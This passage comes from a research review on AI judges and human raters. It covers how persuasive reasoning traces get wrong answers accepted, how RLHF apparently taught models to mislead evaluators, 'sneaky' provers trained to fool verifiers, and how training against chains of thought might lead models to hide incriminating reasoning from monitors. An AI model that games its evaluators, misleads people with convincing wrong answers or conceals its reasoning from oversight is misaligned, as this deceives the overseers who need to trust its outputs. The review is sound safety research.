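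Half of the participants first answered two clarifying questions from the assistant. These people felt better understood, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including wrong ones. They were also more likely to accept a recommendation that broke a requirement if a clarifying question had covered that part of the decision. In an invented example, an assistant asks whether someone wants a professional to install the lock, respects that choice, and then recommends an installer who can't come for ten days.

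The questions also made the recommendations more personal, which gave people another reason to accept them, and asking about preferences differs from stating an interpretation. But a display that asks users to confirm the model's interpretation could have the same drawback. Users who have confirmed it may check the answer less carefully, even though the model can still drop a condition afterwards.

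## AI judges shown the reasoning behind an answer

Developers use AI judges to grade test answers and training data when human reviewers would be too slow or expensive. Human readers may leave the reasoning unopened or stop partway through, whereas an AI judge processes all the text it is given. It still has to detect when an answer addresses a different problem. AI monitors that watch for misbehaviour often do better when they can see a model's reasoning, but the results for grading answers are more mixed.

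### Ten judges and 500 factual questions

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models grade answers with and without the full reasoning trace. One set of 500 questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions people had typed into Google. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, wrote the answers and got 23.2% right.

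The paper defines "overconfidence" as the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, but the published figures add up only if they are shares of all 500 answers. For example, when Qwen3-8B judged answers with the reasoning visible, its overconfidence was 65.8%. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, its false acceptance rate was 65.8 ÷ 76.8, or 86%. The table gives rates converted this way for four of the judges. Each cell shows the rate without the reasoning and then with it.

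| Judge | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 0.4 → −0.6 |

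All seven weaker judges accepted more answers when they saw the reasoning, as the persuasion hypothesis predicts, but the three stronger judges accepted fewer.

Claude's verdicts were correct 75.8% of the time without the reasoning and 84.0% with it, but they improved only because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by more than three to one. With the reasoning, Claude accepted 29 of the 384 wrong answers, down from 110. It also rejected 51 of the 116 right answers, up from 11. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74%.

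Claude had become stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its d′, which measures that ability, fell from 1.9 to 1.6. The fall has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so it could be due to chance.

Part of the strictness may come from the prompt. Judges were instructed to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge with a slight doubt about a right answer counts as having rejected it. The size of Claude's shift may not be typical. When two larger Qwen models supplied the answers, Claude's acceptance rate fell from 14% without the reasoning to 10% with it for one model, and from 12% to 9% for the other.

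On easy questions, seeing the reasoning can make an AI judge seem more discerning than it is. On school mathematics problems, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it saw the reasoning, because it accepted almost every answer. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, compared with 12 without the reasoning.

A judge that reads closely will also find real faults in the reasoning behind right answers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used artificial school mathematics problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of right answers came with an invalid reasoning trace. A judge that rejects an answer for any flaw in its reasoning would reject all of these right answers.

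A stricter judge will reject some misframed answers by accident, so an experimenter needs to know why it rejected them. In their study of AI judges, Chen and colleagues recorded a "right-reason hit" when a judge rejected a faulty recommendation and named the requirement that the recommendation broke. The same method would suit misframed answers, because a judge that rejects the 81% in the coin example on the grounds that "the arithmetic looks doubtful" has not noticed the misreading.

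### Traces that convince

One question in the Natural Questions dataset is who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". The answer key lists Lisa Stelly, but Qwen3-8B answered Amanda Kessel. Early in its trace, it places the song on the wrong album, *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*. It then guesses that the girl was a fan, names her, adds that she was dating a friend of the band, and expresses certainty. Nothing in the trace supports the name, but the details fit together. Tu and colleagues use this example to explain how a trace can remain coherent after an early mistake and so mislead weak judges.

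The same trace could also have helped a judge that knew which album the song is on, by giving it a reason to doubt the answer. The name alone would not have done so. But a misframed answer may contain no false fact for the judge to recognize.

Another question, which asks when Toyota first came to the United States, comes closer to misframing. The answer key gives 1957, but Qwen3-8B answered 1958. Its trace dates the company's first car sale there to 1958 and mentions that some sources might give 1957 for the first import. A judge that saw the trace could tell that the answer depended on what "came to" means. Tu and colleagues don't report separate results for questions like this.

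Reasoning from a stronger model misled even the strong judges. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4% of its answers right. Claude accepted about 12% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 63% with it, and GPT-4o went from 17% to 87%. This time the judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude's d′ fell from 2.6 to 0.4 and GPT-4o's from 2.5 to 0.7, far more than chance would explain. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test this. If they are right, misframed answers from capable models should be especially persuasive.

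To find out what judges respond to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, into Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces. They then made some of these statements false. The answers stayed the same, and 44.8% of them were right.

| Share of answers accepted | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
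| No reasoning | 63.0% | 74.8% | 50.6% | 45.2% |
| Original trace | 91.0% | 97.2% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant facts at the start | 61.0% | 92.8% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Irrelevant facts at the end | 86.0% | 95.4% | 39.2% | 1.8% |
| Falsified facts at the start | 47.6% | 95.2% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

Irrelevant facts at the start of the trace cancelled its entire persuasive effect on Qwen3-8B. With them, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted almost no answers, so the irrelevant facts must have led it to reject nearly all the correct ones. Making the facts false often lowered acceptance further, but adding more false statements did not consistently increase the effect.

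Most judges also reacted more strongly to out-of-place facts at the start of the reasoning. A model usually restates the question there, so judges might be more likely to notice a misreading in that position. But a misreading such as "at least" in place of "at most" is far less conspicuous than a sentence about the Earth's orbit.

A judge can also start answering a different question itself. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by about ten points when a prompt told it to be lenient and give partial credit, because it began to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The paper describes this as a shift from "is the answer correct?" to "is the reasoning attempt reasonable?" A judge that makes this shift can accept an answer to the wrong question if the reasoning seems reasonable.

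### Newer judges

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are no longer leading models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges that can read images, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges graded 180 answers that GPT-5.4 mini had written to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Of these answers, 96 were wrong.

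| Average over 14 judges | Answer only | Post hoc explanation | Reasoning written with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 57.6% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| Right answers accepted | 76.7% | 87.4% | 88.3% |

Acceptance bias rose by about 0.4 with either text, while the average change in d′ was close to zero. This is almost exactly the "persuaded" outcome in the invented experiment at the start. Judges also accepted more than a third of the wrong answers with explanations that they had marked "definitely incorrect" when they saw the answers alone.

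Two control conditions help explain why. Generic text that looked like an explanation but had no specific content made judges slightly more likely to reject answers, so the mere presence of text didn't persuade them. Reasoning taken from a different question made all 14 judges much stricter, and they rejected 31 percentage points more of the right answers. AI judges evidently notice when reasoning belongs to an entirely different question, much as Rogers and Norton's listeners noticed the obvious dodge. Cai and colleagues didn't test reasoning about a nearly identical question.

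The explanations didn't sway two of the judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts hardly changed, and GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The ability to answer the questions doesn't explain this, because Luna could answer only 47% of them, while Gemini 3 Flash could answer 74% and still accepted more answers when shown explanations. On a separate set of image questions, the explanations swayed Luna too.

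### Solving the problem before judging

Tu and colleagues asked their judges for an immediate verdict, without reasoning first, but extra reasoning doesn't seem to help reliably. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge set-ups and found that lower reasoning effort did not make judges less accurate or more lenient. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how four models weigh sources and found that plausible-sounding methods swayed them whether or not they reasoned first. Cai and colleagues tested several remedies, including having judges solve the problem before seeing the answer, and report only limited protection that varied from model to model.

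In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied how AI judges grade when they have time to think. They collected 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems that reached the expected answer through faulty reasoning. Some solutions had their steps shuffled, some lacked a necessary step and some argued in a circle. For the rest, the researchers had deleted from the question a fact that the solution still used. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The researchers told them to judge the reasoning and gave them graded examples, which included shuffled steps and a missing fact.

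Each of the nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems itself. Yet OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 75% of the faulty solutions, GPT-5 to 48%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, to 17%. In a separate test with easier problems, 195 people spotted the fault 75% of the time, slightly less often than they could solve such problems (81%).

The judges' own reasoning suggests a cause. They often solved the problem themselves, saw that their answer matched, and then overlooked or excused the faults. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution correctly says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 noticed the gap but gave full marks, reasoning that the student must have done the subtraction "internally".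 Some teachers would do the same, so part of the result reflects generous marking.

The researchers also took faulty solutions that four open-weight models had approved and made the correct final answers wrong by adding 1. The models then rejected between 51% and 87% of these solutions. They had evidently relied heavily on the answer, but some still approved solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

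This habit of solving the problem first could help judges catch misframed answers. A judge that solves the coin problem as the teacher intended gets one half and can tell that 81% is wrong without following any of the steps. The same nine models withheld full marks from at least 97.4% of solutions with wrong answers. Some of those solutions may have been misframed, because the instructions for generating them listed misreading the problem as a possible mistake, but Sun and colleagues don't report how many were.

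Results are less encouraging when a fact has been deleted from the question. Suppose the original question describes a class of 24 students, half of them reading and a third playing board games, and asks how many are doing homework. The altered version asks only how many are doing homework, but the solution still starts from 24 students, a number the question no longer gives. Three open-weight models spotted such mismatches between 63% and 73% of the time, although they were told to fail any solution that relied on invented premises.

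Sun and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a solution was sound. The classifier did far better than the model's own verdicts on shuffled steps, catching 84% of cases in gpt-oss-20b, compared with the model's 23%. The model seemed to detect the disorder but discount it. On deleted facts, the classifier did no better than the model (66% and 68%), so the model had probably not detected the mismatch at all. Sun and colleagues could not inspect the frontier models this way, but Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the others on deleted facts.

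Accepting such a solution may not always be a mistake. If a teacher left out the class size by accident, the solution answers the intended problem. But neither the solver nor the judge can tell from the text whether the omission was accidental, and a judge that assumes a class size without saying so won't prompt the teacher to check.

### When the judge misreads the question too

Solving the problem independently exposes a misreading only if the judge doesn't share it. A judge that also reads "at most" as "at least" will get 26/32 and take the match as confirmation. When the two readings lead to different answers, the chance of exposure is:

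P(exposed) = 1 − P(judge misreads in the same way, given that the solver did)

Suppose, hypothetically, that the solver and the judge each misread 10% of questions, and that when both misread a question, they misread it the same way. If their misreadings are unrelated, the judge exposes 90% of the solver's. If they are correlated at 0.21, the judge shares about 29% of the solver's misreadings and exposes only 71%. If the mistake is in the written question, as it was for Erdős problem 75, both will solve the flawed version and the judge will expose almost nothing. Aletheia's verifier had much the same problem when a question relied on a definition that neither it nor the generator had been given.

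The 0.21 is a measured value, though for judges' errors in general. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found this average correlation between the errors of ten AI judges. The standard formula for correlated measurements turns it into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Unanimous agreement among ten judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Misreadings may well be more correlated than other errors, since the same awkward wording can mislead every judge.

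Other studies also find that judges share the mistakes of the models they grade:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer right when they would have given it too. The effect is strongest for models from the same company or family.
- A proof grader built on OpenAI's o3, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), misgraded 28.9% of o3's own solutions, more than for any other model it graded.
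- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge tended to go wrong on the same items. Its list of possible causes includes overly literal reading and conventions that nobody had written down, but the data couldn't separate these from the others.

Having a model review its own work is risky, even if its reviews are consistent, because it may approve an answer by repeating the misunderstanding that produced it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something that met a requirement, then to judge whether it did. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more mistakes from a list that physicians had confirmed. This pattern appeared when comparing models but not when comparing topics within one model, and ten models are too few to establish a cause.

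### Changing the question or comparing the wording

A checker can ask a slightly different question instead of repeating the same one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, tried this on school mathematics with LLaMA-2-7B, a weak model from 2023. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and doubled the result to get $82 instead of the correct $18. Each step of the arithmetic is correct, so a program that checked the trace for internal consistency found nothing wrong.

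Hegde's method reruns the model's written steps with changed numbers. If the price rises to $5, the steps give $205. The program then asks the model the changed question, and in this case the model answered $450. The mismatch suggests that the model has no stable method behind its trace, and the program can detect the mismatch without being given the right answer.

The changed-question test worked much better than checking the trace alone when the model had misread the question and then correctly solved its misread version. It flagged 157 of 185 such traces (85%), while checking the trace alone flagged 28%. But it also flagged more of the correct traces, 45.5% compared with 18%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 for the changed-question test and 0.3 for checking the trace alone.

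Much of this success probably depends on the model's weakness. LLaMA-2-7B got only 29% of the changed questions right, so its answers often failed to match its earlier method. A stronger model that misreads "at most" will probably misread it again when the number of coin tosses changes from five to six. Its new answer will then fit the old steps, and Hegde acknowledges that a repeated misreading can pass the test.

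A more direct approach is to have the judge compare the two problems and ignore the solution. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for the Lean proof assistant. After Lean has checked a proof, a separate AI judge decides whether the formal statement matches the original question. The designers assume that confirming a match is easier than writing the statement.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) tested this kind of comparison on 92 mathematics problems. Models received each problem in English, its translation into Lean, and a description of one kind of fault to look for, such as a missing condition or a changed definition. They caught most of the mismatches but raised enough false alarms that a person had to check the results. The judges had no solution to read, so they saw no argument that might persuade them the translation was right.

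## Training that rewards convincing answers

In several of the experiments so far, people and AI judges accepted more wrong answers when a persuasive explanation came with them. If developers train a model on such verdicts, it could learn to write explanations of that kind. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers, often after only a few minutes' reading.
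2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the first model, over many rounds, so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

The model earns its reward for approval, and wrong answers can win approval too:

approval = share right × chance that raters accept a right answer + share wrong × chance that they accept a wrong one

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that raters accept 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones (these numbers are invented). Raters then accept 55% of its answers overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 65% of them, the overall rate rises to 67.5%. The model would have to get about 92% of its answers right to gain as much through accuracy alone. Training can therefore favour persuasion without anyone intending it, especially on questions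 the model finds hard.

Training that rewards convincing answers could also reward answers to the wrong question. A rater who spends three minutes checking steps may score a tidy solution to an easier problem higher than a messy attempt at the intended one.

### Reading questions and programs, before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human approval has this effect. They used two small models from 2023, one for reading-comprehension questions and one for programming.

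In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

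The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had typically written only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
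|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

The models' answers became hardly any more accurate. If the share of right answers stayed exactly the same, the table also shows where the extra approval went. Accepting one more wrong answer adds a wrong verdict, while accepting one more right answer removes one, so:

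extra wrong answers accepted = ½ × (change in approval + change in wrong verdicts)

For programming, the extra approvals of wrong answers come to about 14 points, which is all of the extra approval. For reading with the task-specific reward model, they come to about 11 points. Total approval rose by only six, so approvals of right answers must have fallen by about five. In most of the earlier experiments, a persuasive display led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Here the training also made evaluators worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

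The evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't become careless.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, and one started by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The model's programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but only the earlier program failed the evaluator's own tests.

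When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that rewarding approval, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the models to mislead people.

### A dispute over missing text

The result is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward models never received the passages, so they could score arguments only on how good they sounded. The training also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

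Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passages and having the newer Llama 3.1 reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, but probably not all of it.

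They didn't repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether people would have found the corrected model's remaining mistakes unusually convincing. They also didn't rerun the version with the task-specific reward model. They say Wen and colleagues defend the limited information as a realistic part of the design, since real raters can't check long texts either, but the original paper doesn't mention it. Both sides agree that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows it happening under normal conditions.

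The experiment still provides evidence about what approval training does when a model has no way to learn the right answer. Misframed answers can arise in that situation, because if a user leaves out a condition, neither the model nor the reward model has it, and training can only reward an answer that looks good for the question as written. The cut-off programming problems may have produced misframed answers by accident, since a program can correctly solve the first part of a problem and ignore a later condition.

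Later studies support parts of the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth of what they wrote. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a more deliberate method, in which a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn of a conversation. This could make models substantially more persuasive. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), the *Levers* study included 76,977 participants and 19 models. Its developers were aiming for persuasion, so it shows that training can produce persuasiveness, but not that ordinary approval training does so by accident.

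### Convincing explanations of false claims

Two other experiments tested how people respond to fluent explanations of wrong answers. They offer evidence on whether such explanations convince people, but not on whether training leads models to produce them, because neither experiment compared a model before and after training.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which players write true or false statements to fool each other. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. People who saw its verdict and explanation judged 87% of the claims correctly when ChatGPT was right, but only 35% when it was wrong, which is worse than they would have done without help.

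| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | Acceptance bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |

(The last two columns follow from the accuracy figures. Each claim is either true or false, so 35% accuracy means that people sided with 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. Three of the groups never saw its verdict, and for them "acceptance" means reaching the same one.)

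Contrasting arguments raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% on the claims it got right. The arguments made people less likely to side with ChatGPT but left their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones almost unchanged. This trade-off is much like the one between the trace and the two-sided explanations of exam answers that Palod and colleagues tested.

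People had a slightly higher d′ with the Wikipedia passages, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute with the explanation. With 16 people in each group, small differences in d′ mean little. The experiment had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict alone, so the explanation may not be what misled people.

When people did overrule a wrong explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were that it contradicted itself. This kind of flaw became rarer after training in the Wen experiment.

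*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included the missing comparison. Its 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's feedback and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a short reason written by GPT-3. Half of the feedback was deceptive.

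| Effect of deceptive feedback on belief | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Added effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label caused most of the harm, and adding the explanation increased that harm by a little under half. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people who already lean towards the truth have less room to change their ratings when the AI agrees with them.

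When an explanation's stated reason didn't logically support its label, people believed false headlines 0.35 points less. For true headlines, bad logic made no significant difference. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but that would do little against a valid argument that answers the wrong question.

The experiment also had a trivia half, and one of its published examples has the labels reversed. The example lists "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the statement that the box is bright orange as a deception, but flight recorders are orange. The results above come from the headlines half.

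More recent work doesn't support the idea that false arguments are generally more persuasive than true ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a conversational assistant persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did, but the quiz takers still avoided the wrong answer most of the time.

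### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Training can also reward answers for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They trained a strong model, the *prover*, against a much weaker one, the *verifier*, which had about a thousandth of its computing power. Each round had two stages:

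1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of the prover's solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for right solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so.

The next verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

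For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that contractors given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these as they had judging solutions from before the training. With so little time, they may have made some of those mistakes because the solutions were long.

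People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were right. The method therefore preserved people's ability to check the model but didn't raise it above its starting level. The evidence is fairly solid, with almost 16,000 judgments from about 70 contractors on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

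The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as the prover trained solely for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two provers' final accuracy at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

Kim and Lee's remedy uses two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the *translator*, rewrites the solution so that a weak verifier can check it. Training rewards the translator for keeping the solver's answer and for convincing the verifier when that answer is right, but penalizes it for being convincing when the answer is wrong. In their test, the solver got 57.0% of problems right, the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, and a prover trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

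This works only if the verifier can catch mistakes. In a set-up much closer to approval training, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. The prover could learn to fool weaker verifiers until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right.

### Changed quantities among the sneaky solutions

The four experiments, by Wen, Si, Danry, Kirchner and their colleagues, recorded only whether an answer or verdict was right. None scored answers to the wrong question separately.

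The sneaky solutions come closest to answering the wrong question. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover made an arithmetic error, multiplying 5 by 9 and getting 36. In the third round, it repeated that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya but then multiplied by five, making her 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic was correct, but it solved a problem in which Shawna is five times as old as Aliya. In another example from late in training, Kirchner and colleagues trace the error to a wrong translation of the words into equations.

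These examples are too few to establish a trend, but they fit what one would expect. As the verifier gets better at catching bad arithmetic, a prover rewarded for getting wrong answers accepted should turn more to changing the problem. The next verifier then trains on those solutions alongside the original question, so it could learn to detect the change. Checkability training is therefore a promising defence against misframed answers, provided the answer key reflects the intended problem.

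"Easy to check" can also mean several things. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that some researchers ask whether a weak checker can reject bad answers, while others ask whether a person can follow the text. A person can find an answer very easy to follow even when it misframes the question.

### Training the reply and training the trace

In the Kirchner experiment, people checked the same text that the prover used to solve the problem. Reasoning models usually write a trace and a separate reply, so a developer can reward the reply for being clear or popular without applying those rewards to the trace. Kirchner and colleagues favour a similar separation, because training pressure on the trace could make the model less accurate and might teach it to hide its intentions.

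Even when training leaves the trace alone, rewarding the final answer changes the reasoning that leads to it. OpenAI says its GPT-5 reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognize mistakes. The prover trained only for right answers shows that such reasoning can become very hard to read.

Grading the trace directly has a different drawback, because a model might learn to write a misleading trace that scores well. For example, it might leave out incriminating thoughts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI has a policy against grading traces for this reason, but in 2026 it discovered that it had accidentally let graders read them in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its own analysis suggested that this hadn't made the traces less useful for monitoring.

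Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts that the company exposed traces to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also did so for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. ("CoT" is short for "chain of thought", another name for a trace.)

The developers mainly worry that a model could conceal misbehaviour, but the same pressure might affect answers to the wrong question. If a grader gives higher scores to traces that sound decisive, the model may learn to leave out sentences such as "the question could also mean at most two heads", even if it is no more certain about what the user meant.
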